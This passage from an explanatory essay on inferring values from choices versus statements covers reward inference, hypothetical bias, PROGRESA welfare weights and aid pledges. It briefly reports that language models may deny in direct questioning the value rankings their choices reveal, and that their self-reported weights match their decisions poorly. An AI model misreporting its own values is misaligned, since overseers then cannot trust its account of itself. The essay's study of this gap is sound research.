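The noisily rational formula also needs a list of the available options, and the observer may get the list wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, suppose the law requires a ministry to buy food aid from its own country's farmers. An observer who thinks the ministry could have bought cheaper food elsewhere will underestimate how much it cares about the people it feeds.

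Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot assumed that each person was choosing from a particular list of routes, and the researchers varied how that list differed from the person's actual one. Some differences did no harm on average. The robot did worst when its list included a better route than any the person knew but left out some of the routes the person was considering. It then lost 2.06 points of reward on average, compared with 0.23 when its list also included all of the person's routes.

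In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone knows only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If all the other routes on the robot's list are shorter and safer, the person seems to have chosen the worst one, and the robot concludes that they want to spend as long as possible in lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list, which is more likely to include whatever the person was considering. But a longer list may contain near-duplicates, which distort the formula's results in the same way as the red and blue buses.

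The ministry's choices show how large this effect can be. When the programme abroad produced 40 units, the ministry chose it 20% of the time, and when it produced 60 units, 50% of the time. Treating the programme abroad as one option gave w = 0.167 and β = 0.42. Now suppose that "abroad" meant any one of five near-identical clinics. The ministry first decided between home and abroad, and then picked a clinic at random. An observer who lists the clinics as separate options will calculate

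P(abroad) = 5exp(βwB) / (5exp(βwB) + exp(10β))

where B is the benefit that each clinic would produce. Fitting this to the same two percentages gives β = 0.58 and a lower weight, w = 0.12. With 64 clinics on the list, the estimated weight would be 0.083, which is half of 0.167.

The observer could detect this mistake by watching how the ministry responds to changes in the home programme, but not to changes in the benefits abroad, because the formulas with five clinics and with one give the same percentage for every value of B. If the home programme produced 5 units and each clinic produced 60, the ministry would choose a clinic 89% of the time, while the observer would expect 95%. This matters for real budgets because whether health projects abroad take up one line or fifty may depend more on accounting rules than on what the government was choosing between.

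### Do language models expect people to make mistakes?

People increasingly rely on language models to work out what they want, so it matters how these models expect people to choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on existing data on people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. A perfectly rational player would take the gamble with the higher expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

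When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, but people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The predictions and the real choices had a correlation of 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse, inferring preferences from choices. They showed the models 47 choices between sets of sweets and had them judge how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People's ranking, in turn, almost exactly matched the one implied by the noisily rational formula, with a correlation of 0.98. So people interpret others as more rational than they are, and the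 language models did the same.

This is a reason not to rely too much on human judges as a standard, which is how Evans and colleagues used them with their diners. Their judges did allow for temptation when the map suggested it, but a list of sweets gives no sign that the person might be tempted or misinformed.

Studies from 2026 found that language models often share people's biases when they make their own choices. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models pick up biases by imitating the people described in their training data. They may imitate a behaviour even when the text warns that it is a bias, in which case research on human error could make models more prone to the same errors.

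A model that shares people's biases won't necessarily expect them in others. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this more directly with 1,648 people who made decisions while talking to a chatbot. People's choices depended on how the chatbot described the options, and they tended to stick with whichever option it presented as the existing one. A demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of these effects.

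The researchers then gave language models each person's demographic details and conversation, and asked what the person would choose. The predictions showed the same biases, including the effect of the demanding conversation, though their accuracy varied across decisions. Models in the GPT-4 family predicted people's choices better than the newer GPT-5 did.

Predicting a bias is easier than working out what someone would want without it. A model may correctly predict that a person will keep the existing option without showing whether the person likes that option or has never thought about changing it. Similarly, a government that repeats last year's aid budget may favour that budget or may never have reconsidered it.

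## When words and actions disagree, which shows what someone values?

A minister who says that a hungry child abroad matters as much as one at home is claiming a welfare weight of 1. If the same minister's budget implies a weight of 0.05, an observer has to decide which number to believe, or how to interpret both. Both are indirect evidence of what the minister values, and they tend to be wrong for different reasons.

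People can say they care without giving anything up. Someone who tells an interviewer that they would give $100 to famine relief doesn't have to find the $100, and may not think about what else it would have bought. Answers also depend on wording. A question about saving children from starvation brings different things to mind than one about overseas budget support, even if the money would pay for the same food. Most people also want the interviewer to think well of them, which leads to what psychologists call social desirability bias.

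People usually have to give something up to act, but their actions reflect more than their values. People act on false beliefs, repeat what they did last time, give in to temptation and choose from whatever options they have. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, give the example of people who believe life is priceless but don't wear a seat belt. They also criticise the common practice of measuring how much people value a longer life by how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The people who take such jobs may mind danger less than most, and they have to judge small differences in the risk of death, which people do badly.

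The wish to look good can affect actions as well as words. In the double-blind dictator games mentioned earlier, people gave less than Andreoni and Miller's students did.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied this gap for decades because many things have no market price. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, lawyers had to work out the cost of cleaning up Alaska's coast and protecting its wildlife (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Contingent valuation estimates the value of such things by asking people what they would pay for them. People usually say they would pay more than they do when the money is real, a difference economists call hypothetical bias.

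Measuring this bias requires a real payment that shows how much something is worth to the buyer. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe a lottery that does this. A participant states the most they would pay for an item such as a mug, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the participant must buy the mug at that price. Someone who values the mug at $6 does best to say $6. Saying $8 might force them to buy it for $7, and saying $4 might make them miss the chance to buy it for $5.

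Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies of consumer goods and found that people were willing to pay on average 21% more when a purchase was hypothetical than when it was real. The gap was larger for expensive products, perhaps because a hypothetical purchase doesn't have to fit anyone's budget. Reviews that also cover public goods, such as environmental protection, find larger gaps. Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, and Crane reports that people in those studies said they would spend about twice as much as they did. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, also finds that people exaggerate by a factor of two.

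These averages hide a lot of variation. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The average ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme cases pulled up the average. The ratio was 25 in one comparison and about 0.75 in another. The bias tended to grow with the amount people stated. They add that their results depend heavily on the statistical model, and that no comprehensive theory explains the bias.

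Reviewers also disagree about which kind of question produces the least bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount, and Penn and Hu also found that choice experiments reduced bias. But in Schmidt and Bijmolt's data, inferring what people would pay from their choices among products overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than asking them directly.

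Some simple changes to surveys seem to close much of the gap. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis, warning people about the tendency to exaggerate, and asking them not to, reduced the gap by 41%. Stressing that honest answers matter reduced it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were of their answers reduced it by 99%. The last figure needs some caution because researchers can use the certainty ratings to count an unsure "yes" as a "no", and they have to choose the cut-off. If they choose the one that makes the answers match real payments, the match is not independent evidence that the answers are accurate.

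This research shows how well people's statements predict their payments, but none of it tests which of the two is closer to what people value. Murphy and colleagues assume that real payments are an unbiased measure of true value, and the term "hypothetical bias" contains the same assumption.

### Giving priority to actions

The main argument for trusting actions is that they involve trade-offs. A government that spends a billion dollars on famine relief can't spend the same money on hospitals, whereas a minister can promise both. Actions are also a natural guide to what a person or government will do next. And if sincere words always outweighed actions, a government could claim any level of concern for foreigners and nothing it did would count against the claim.

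But even a real payment can misrepresent what people value. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, each of whom would pay up to $50 for a clean river. Cleaning it costs $20,000. If a neighbour goes round with a collection box, each resident may put in nothing and hope that the others will pay. An observer who sees the empty box will conclude that the river is worthless to them. Yet all of them would gain from a $20 tax to clean it, and might well vote for one. A resident who votes for the tax but gives nothing to the collection isn't being inconsistent, because only the vote would make everyone else pay too.

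People's actions can also conflict with each other. Someone might set an alarm for six to go running, then turn it off and go back to sleep. Both are actions, so a rule that favours actions over words doesn't tell us whether this person wants to run. Most of us would find out by asking them later in the day, which means relying on what they say.

When someone gives up a lot to make a choice, that shows they took it seriously, but not that they understood it. For example, smokers who regret smoking keep buying cigarettes despite the high price.

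### Giving priority to considered statements

The economist Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference in several works of the 1970s, most famously "Rational Fools" (1977). In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites his friend to choose, and is annoyed when the friend takes the large apple. The friend asks which one he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," he replies, so the friend asks why he is complaining, since he got it. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, and an observer who saw him do it would wrongly conclude that he prefers small apples.

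Sen also distinguishes two reasons for helping others. You act from sympathy if you help because another person's suffering makes you feel worse, and from commitment if you help because you think the suffering is wrong, even though helping won't make you any happier. Two officials might help Amina equally often, one from sympathy and one from commitment, and an observer would infer the same welfare weight for both. But the sympathetic official might stop helping once Amina is out of sight, while the committed one would carry on. The observer might discover this difference by talking to them.

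A single ranking inferred from choices also leaves out what people think of their own preferences. Someone who eats meat every day may wish they liked vegetarian food more. Sen argued that economists had exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them and underestimated how hard it is to learn from their choices.

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ. The table shows how each might affect a household or a government.

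| Condition | A household | A government |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Stays in the pension plan the employer chose | Repeats last year's aid budget |
| Complexity | Picks one mortgage out of hundreds | Compares dozens of health and farming programmes |
| Little experience | Decides once when to retire | Has a new minister facing a first famine |
| Marketing by others | Buys a heavily advertised investment | Funds a project that contractors lobbied for |
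| Costs and benefits at different times | Puts off saving | Cuts prevention work that would pay off after the next election |

When these conditions are absent, choices are a better guide. A shopper who has bought the same brand of coffee for years, after trying the others, probably likes it. When the conditions are present, Beshears and colleagues recommend several ways to better identify people's interests, such as requiring them to make an active choice, looking at what they choose after long experience, and giving them better information. Beshears and colleagues also recommend asking people what they want, but don't treat this as sufficient by itself.

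Abdel Haq and colleagues also conclude that revealed preferences are not automatically better than stated ones, and they designed a survey to avoid some of the problems with both. They wrote short stories of complete lives that varied in income, age at death and working conditions, and asked about 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Each story gave the age at death, so respondents didn't have to weigh a small change in the risk of dying. The typical respondent spent more than two minutes on each pair, much longer than most people spend on a survey question.

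Still, these were hypothetical choices, and reflection doesn't guarantee honesty or self-knowledge. People who think for longer about why they give so little to charity may come up with a better excuse. Someone also has to decide how much thought a statement needs before it counts, and may be tempted to dismiss unwelcome answers as poorly thought through.

One way to test whether a considered statement reflects someone's values is to make it easy to act on. Suppose an employee has said for years that she wants to give 5% of her salary to hungry people abroad, but hasn't, and her employer offers to deduct it automatically. If she accepts, her statements were probably a better guide to her values than her earlier behaviour, but if she reads the offer carefully and declines, the behaviour probably was.

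### Combining both kinds of evidence

An observer may be able to use both words and actions. If both are imperfect measures of a single underlying welfare weight, the observer can combine them, as Jeon and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations.

Suppose a survey of ministers suggests a weight of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, and their spending suggests a weight of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the most precise way to average the estimates is to weight each one by 1 divided by its squared standard error:

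w = (0.40/0.20² + 0.05/0.10²) / (1/0.20² + 1/0.10²) = (10 + 5) / (25 + 100) = 0.12

The spending counts for four times as much as the survey because its standard error is half as large. The combined estimate has a standard error of 1/√125, or about 0.09, slightly smaller than the 0.1 from the spending alone.

The observer should also check whether both estimates could be measuring the same weight. They differ by 0.35, with a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.10²), or about 0.22. If the ministers' words and actions did reflect the same weight, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so it's possible that they do. If both standard errors were half as large, the combined estimate would still be 0.12 and would look twice as precise. But a difference of at least 0.35 would then arise by chance only about once in 500 times, so at least one of the estimates would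 almost certainly be biased.

Averaging doesn't remove bias. Imagine that the ministers' true weight is 0.20. They want to look compassionate, which raises the survey estimate by 0.20, and they overlook many of the benefits of aid, which lowers the spending estimate by 0.15. The two estimates then come out at 0.40 and 0.05, as before. The survey makes up a fifth of the average and the spending four fifths, so the bias in the combined estimate is

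0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.08

This is why the estimate is 0.12 instead of 0.20. Collecting a hundred times as much data would shrink both standard errors to a tenth, but the estimate would stay at about 0.12. The observer would report a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.14, which excludes the correct value of 0.20.

The formula can also give the most weight to the worse source. If a government repeats its aid budget out of habit, its spending barely changes from year to year, so the spending estimate has a small standard error. But the estimate may still be far from what ministers value.

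Even unlimited data of this kind can't reveal the size of each bias. If both estimates were perfectly precise, the observer would know that the true weight plus the survey's bias is 0.40 and the true weight plus the spending's bias is 0.05. These are two equations with three unknowns, so any weight fits. If the observer is sure that the ministers exaggerate in surveys and that their spending understates their concern, the weight must lie between 0.05 and 0.40. But if some of the spending buys diplomatic favours, even 0.05 might be too high.

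With outside evidence about the biases, the observer can correct each estimate before combining them. Suppose ministers report in surveys twice the weight they actually give to people abroad, and officials notice only half the benefits abroad. The corrected survey estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, and the corrected spending estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. The survey now counts for four times as much as the spending, and the combined estimate rises from 0.12 to 0.18.

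Research on hypothetical bias often finds that people say they would pay about twice what they actually pay. Using that factor to correct a survey assumes that payments show what people value, so an observer who thinks that spending understates concern should correct the survey by less. The factor also applies to dollars, not welfare weights. In Horner and colleagues' model of giving, the weight is the amount given divided by the amount kept. Someone with $1,000 who says they would give $200 but gives only $100 has overstated the gift by a factor of 2, but the weight by a factor of 2.25.

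### Preferences that people construct

All of this assumes there is one true weight to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons. They point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. If spending shows a disposition and a pledge expresses a judgment, averaging the two makes little sense, however precisely we measure each.

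Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, such as fairness, kindness or safety, then try to weigh these evaluations against each other, and finally choose. How they weigh them can depend on the context, and sometimes they can't do it at all. One example is a person who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, because a little extra money in one country might not settle the choice, as it would if they were indifferent.

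Some of the best-known evidence that people construct preferences comes from experiments that psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered people two bets of similar expected value, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for a higher price to sell the riskier one. A fixed value for each bet can't explain this pattern unless people also make systematic errors. One explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the size of the prize when they name a price.

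A government might likewise give the interests of people abroad different weights on different occasions. At a summit on hunger, its ministers compare pledges by how compassionate and fair they are. When they write the budget, they compare famine relief with hospitals and tax cuts. Weights of 0.40 at the summit and 0.05 in the budget could both accurately describe how the ministers weighed those interests at the time.

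The values that language models appear to hold also depend on context. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a statistical model of noisy choice to the answers, and calculated how many lives in one country each language model would trade for one in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, although models may deny such rankings if asked directly. Its overall preferences changed little when the questions were translated or rephrased. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) presented similar choices to five other models within tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026)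 found that wording alone mattered for three of the five models it tested. All these choices are still only answers to questions about what a model prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead had four models make medical diagnoses, and inferred how they weighed missed illnesses against false alarms and deferring the decision. The inferred weights matched 61–82% of each model's decisions, while the weights the models reported matched only 24–58%. Some of this advantage was inevitable, because the inferred weights had been fitted to those same decisions.

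People's preferences are often quite stable, as they were for most students in the dictator games. But those students faced the same kind of task each time, so the results show only that people can weigh things consistently within one setting. The students in Zurich gave up more for someone who had just treated them kindly, which suggests that the setting matters.

It is also harder to say what counts as a mistake if every preference is constructed. The smoker's wish to quit and desire for a cigarette would then be preferences formed at different moments, with no reason to favour either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that some constructed preferences reflect a person's values better than others. They suggest giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, and working out what someone would choose if they were more thoughtful and better informed. But we would then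 again have to decide whose deliberation was good enough.

Observers can partly test whether a gap between words and actions comes from bias or from construction. If it comes from bias, correcting the known errors should bring the two together, as careful surveys seem to do for some purchases. If a gap remains when people are well informed and take both decisions seriously, they are more likely to be weighing things differently in each setting. To test a government this way, the same ministers would have to set the pledge and the budget at one meeting, using the same estimates of what the money would do. Most governments make these decisions months apart and in different departments, so their records rarely allow this test.

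## Does a government programme favour some people because they count for more or because they gain more?

An official who helps Amina rather than Karin may still count Amina's welfare at only a quarter of Karin's, because the same money does Amina five times as much good. Similarly, a government that puts poor families first in a welfare programme may care more about those families, or may simply expect the money to help them most. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tried to separate these explanations for PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. They estimated how much each household gained, then worked out which welfare weights would best explain the government's ranking of the households.

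### One ranking, three explanations

Suppose a government sets each household's priority by multiplying its welfare weight by how much it would gain, and gives a poor household twice the priority of a richer one. We can infer their relative weights only if we know how much each household would gain.

| Poor household's gain | Richer household's gain | Poor household's weight relative to the richer one's |
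|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.5 |

Björkegren and colleagues use a similar example to show that a government may put the poor first whether it gives them a higher, equal or lower weight than others. In the last row, the government cares only half as much about the poor household but still puts it first, because the household gains four times as much. Someone who saw only the ranking couldn't tell these cases apart.

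An observer also cannot assume that the poorest people always gain the most. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. They found that choosing recipients only by poverty was unattractive by standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences.

### How PROGRESA ranked households

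The Mexican government launched PROGRESA in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time) on condition that they went to regular doctor's appointments or sent their children to school. About 99% of enrolled households met the conditions.

Within poor communities, officials gave each household a poverty score. They first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a formula to predict that classification from characteristics such as family structure, language, occupation and housing materials. Community meetings then reviewed the list of eligible households and changed a few classifications.

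The programme began in stages, so its effects could be measured. Administrators randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to start in summer 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used a survey from November 1999 and focused on 7,767 households with at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. The transfer was nearly the same for all of them, so a household couldn't have ranked low because it was expensive to help.

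They looked at consumption per person, sick days among the younger children and missed school days among the older ones. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child, but hardly changed school attendance. The effects varied a lot between households, and Indigenous households, for example, had larger gains in consumption than others.

### From gains to weights

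Björkegren and colleagues first used the trial to predict each household's gains from its characteristics. They then wrote the value of helping household i as

Sᵢ = wᵢ(b₁cᵢ + b₂hᵢ + b₃mᵢ + a)

where cᵢ is the predicted change in the logarithm of consumption, hᵢ the change in sick days and mᵢ the change in missed school days. The numbers b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the values of these changes, and a is the value of giving a household the transfer whatever its effects. The weight wᵢ compares one Mexican household with another.

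In the model, the government ranks households by Sᵢ plus a random shock, which covers officials' mistakes and errors in measuring the gains. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, the model is an exploded logit, which treats the ranking as a series of noisily rational choices in which the government picks the top household from the whole list, then the next from those that remain, and so on.

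Suppose the values of helping three households are 2, 1 and 0. The first household has a 67% chance of being ranked first, since e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67. The second then has a 73% chance of being ranked above the third, so the chance of this order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. Björkegren and colleagues looked for the weights and values that made the real order of all 7,767 households most probable.

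As with β, a ranking can't determine the absolute scale of the values, so Björkegren and colleagues set both a and the scale of the shocks to 1. Their estimates compare households with each other, and outcomes with the value of the transfer, but they can't show how much the government valued any of these households compared with, say, the taxpayers who funded the programme.

### Why some characteristics must affect only the gains

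If every characteristic that affects a household's gains could also affect its weight, the method would fail, because an observer could set b₁, b₂ and b₃ to zero and explain the whole ranking by weights alone. Björkegren and colleagues avoid this by assuming that some characteristics affect gains but not weights (an exclusion restriction).

In the model, the weights can depend on income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the head of the household. The gains can also depend on finer details, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 or men aged 55 or over live in the household. Two families might be alike in every characteristic that can affect the weights, but one includes a grandfather and would gain more from the transfer. If families like the one with the grandfather consistently rank higher, the model's estimates will indicate that the ranking responds to gains.

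But officials might have ranked families supporting a grandfather higher because they thought those families were needier. The model would then misclassify concern for needy families as a response to gains, a problem Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking itself can't show whether the restriction is true.

Without the restriction, an observer can still assume some of the values and estimate the rest. When Björkegren and colleagues did this, poorer, larger and less educated households still had higher weights. Indigenous households now did too, though their weight was usually not as high as the ranking alone would suggest. The assumed value of consumption was much lower in these versions, and consumption was where indigenous households gained most.

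### The weights behind the ranking

The table gives the logarithm of each estimated weight, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Zero means a characteristic makes no difference, and a positive number means more weight. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of Mexican residents.

| Characteristic | Implied weight if all households gain equally | Implied weight given the estimated gains | Residents' stated weight |
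|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | 0.606 (0.581 to 0.634) | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 0.065 (0.057 to 0.072) |
| Logarithm of income | −0.237 (−0.252 to −0.223) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.071 (−0.270 to 0.129) |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 (0.112 to 0.119) | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 0.015 (−0.018 to 0.048) |
| Each extra year of the head's age | −0.020 (−0.021 to −0.018) | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.005) |
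| Head finished middle school | −1.007 (−1.263 to −0.850) | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.065 (−0.099 to −0.030) |

If all households had gained equally, the ranking would imply that an indigenous household counted for 1.8 times as much as a similar non-indigenous one. Given the estimated gains, it counted for 0.84 times as much. Indigenous households therefore ranked high because they gained more, even though the ranking gave them less weight. The other weights changed less. Doubling a household's income lowered its weight by about 12%, an extra member raised it by 11%, and having a head who had finished middle school roughly halved it.

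The result for indigenous households depends on the method. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight became positive, though still much smaller than the ranking alone would imply. It also became positive when they used only the list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking.

Earlier versions of the study differed too. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021), in *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, used a different sample and a different method of estimating gains, and found that indigenous households gained less than others. The implied weight was therefore higher, at 0.116, but with a standard error of 0.099. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, put the weight on indigenous households 11.7% below that on other households. If the estimated gains are wrong, the inferred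 weights will be wrong too, however good the model of the ranking is.

In their working paper on Kenya, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) warned that simpler prediction methods, including the kind of linear regression behind the main PROGRESA results, could lead a planner to different conclusions. However, Björkegren and colleagues (2025) got similar results for PROGRESA when they replaced the regression with a more flexible machine-learning method.

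### What did the officials believe?

Officials used the poverty score to choose households before the trial had measured anyone's gains. If they thought every household would gain equally, the first column of weights is a better guide to their values than the second, and they did favour indigenous households. Björkegren and colleagues accept that the implied weights can differ from policymakers' own if they had different beliefs. The researchers present the method as a way to audit the policy, so that officials could change a ranking that didn't match their values.

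The officials may not have been weighing gains. They designed the score to predict which households were poor, and a family whose head finished middle school is less likely to be poor, so the score would rank it lower even if nobody thought its welfare mattered less. As with the freeway agency that McFadden studied, the estimates describe a rule that the government acted as if it were following.

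### Did the government overrule parents?

The model also estimates the value of each outcome implied by the ranking. The estimates were 6.07 for log consumption (95% interval 4.04 to 7.19), −0.48 for a missed school day (−1.33 to −0.03) and −0.05 for a child's sick day (−0.52 to 0.56). The interval for sick days includes zero, so the ranking gives no clear evidence about how sickness was valued. For an average household, about 55% of the value of helping came from providing the transfer itself, 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling. Schooling's share is small partly because the programme hardly changed attendance.

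Björkegren and colleagues interpret the high value of consumption as paternalism, meaning that the government valued outcomes differently from the parents who decided how to use the money. Suppose a mother spends 150 pesos of her transfer and saves 50. If she has balanced the two well, moving one more peso from saving to spending makes almost no difference to her. A government that trusted her judgment would value easing her budget but would have no reason to favour families that spend more of the transfer, so the value of consumption in the model would be zero.

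The data strongly reject the hypothesis that all three values are zero. Björkegren and colleagues' *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026) suggests that the programme's designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children, and so favoured households that would consume the transfer instead of saving it.

A government could also look paternalistic simply because it thought money was worth more to very poor families. The test treats the extra money as equally valuable to every household, but 200 pesos probably matter more to a family with very little, and spending them also raises that family's consumption by a larger percentage. The model's weight on income should capture some of this effect, but may miss the rest if recorded income poorly measures how much a family has.

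### What Mexican residents said

In the 2023 survey, 429 residents chose between transfers to different kinds of household. The researchers varied the amounts to find the point at which each person considered two options equally good. For example, someone who considers 100 pesos for one household as good as 110 for another gives the first 10% more weight.

Björkegren and colleagues say the residents' values are similar to those the ranking implies. The typical resident favoured poorer, larger and less educated households, but the intervals for income and size include zero. Residents reduced a household's weight by 6% if its head had finished middle school, compared with 52% in the ranking. They gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others, whereas the ranking gave them less.

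The government revised the poverty score in 2003, and the new version implied weights closer to the residents' answers. The figures were 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196) for indigenous households and −0.072 (−0.109 to −0.039) for log income. But the survey took place twenty years after the revision and used hypothetical choices, so it can't show that either score followed public opinion at the time.

Residents also supported some paternalism. They valued children's health more than they expected parents to, and more than the ranking implied. But the researchers calculated that a ranking based on residents' values would have changed average outcomes very little. Children would have missed 0.162 days of school a month instead of 0.169, and the younger ones would have been sick for 0.634 days instead of 0.645.

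### Weights from income taxes

Economists have long inferred welfare weights from income taxes in a similar way. In the inverse-optimum method, they assume that a government has chosen the best tax schedule for its purposes, then find the weights that would make that schedule the best.

Giving someone an extra dollar through the tax system rarely costs the government exactly a dollar, because people change how much they earn. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, estimated from American tax returns that a $1 tax cut for high earners costs about $0.65, because lower rates lead them to earn more and so pay more tax. Giving low earners another dollar through a tax credit costs about $1.15. A government that valued both dollars equally would give more to high earners, since that is cheaper. The existing tax schedule is therefore optimal only if a dollar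 for low earners is worth about 1.77 times (1.15 / 0.65) as much as a dollar for high earners.

*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applied the method to the tax plans of four parties in the 2002 Dutch election. All four gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. Although the parties disagreed heatedly in public, their weights were close to each other and to those implied by the existing taxes.

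Jacobs and colleagues call these "political weights" because they may reflect a party's need for votes or coalition partners as well as its concern for people. People abroad can't vote in a donor country's elections, so a government might give them a low political weight even if its ministers care about them.

### What foreign aid lacks

Foreign aid rarely provides the kind of data that made the PROGRESA study possible. To apply the same method to a whole aid budget, an observer would need comparable estimates of the gains from clinics, roads and food abroad, and from whatever the money would have bought at home. Even a randomised trial might not be enough, because the data from many trials may not predict well who gains most (*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, 2024).

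Aid also lacks a visible ranking. Mexican officials put families on a single list, but a parliament sets total amounts for different purposes, without ranking a family in Mozambique against one at home. Björkegren and colleagues outline an extension for transfers that vary in size, which assumes that the last peso given to each household does equal good by the government's own weights. To apply this to aid, the observer would have to know how much good the last dollar does in each place, after accounting for any waste.

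A single formula produced the Mexican scores, whereas ministries, agencies and legislators negotiate an aid budget. The method can still find weights that fit a negotiated outcome, but they may not match those of any participant.

An aid agency that used a poverty score to choose households within one country would come much closer to meeting these conditions. An observer could estimate how the agency weighed those households against each other. But none of them would be in the donor country, so the observer couldn't tell whether a foreign family counted for less than one at home, or by how much.

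## How do governments' promises on aid and hunger compare with what they spend?

An observer of foreign aid has no ranking like PROGRESA's, so they have to start with the cruder evidence of how much governments promised and how much they spent.

### What governments promised

The best-known promise is to give 0.7% of national income as official development assistance (ODA). ODA is government aid to poorer countries that meets the definition set by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's history of the target, the Pearson Commission, an international panel, proposed the figure in 1969, and the United Nations General Assembly included it in a resolution in October 1970. Development Initiatives quotes the resolution, in which each economically advanced country "will exert its best efforts" to reach 0.7% by the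 middle of the decade.

A country could therefore miss the target and still argue that it had kept its word. Switzerland never adopted the target, and the United States supported the resolution's general aims but declined to commit to specific targets or timetables. Most other major donors accepted 0.7% as at least a long-term goal.

A few governments later made the promise firmer. The United Kingdom wrote 0.7% into law with the International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015, but the Act only requires a minister who misses the target to explain why to Parliament. The government lowered its aid budget to 0.5% in 2021. France passed a law that year that aimed for 0.7% by 2025.

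The promise on hunger is broader and vaguer. In September 2015, all 193 UN member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals. The second, Zero Hunger, is to end hunger by 2030 and ensure that everyone has enough safe and nutritious food all year round. The goal doesn't set an amount for any country to pay, so no government can break the promise through a single budget.

In March 2025 the United States told the General Assembly that it rejected the goals. It was already cutting its aid, so its words now matched its actions more closely, but it was not giving hungry people any more help. A government can have a small gap between its words and actions either because it keeps its promises or because it has stopped making them.

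### What they spent

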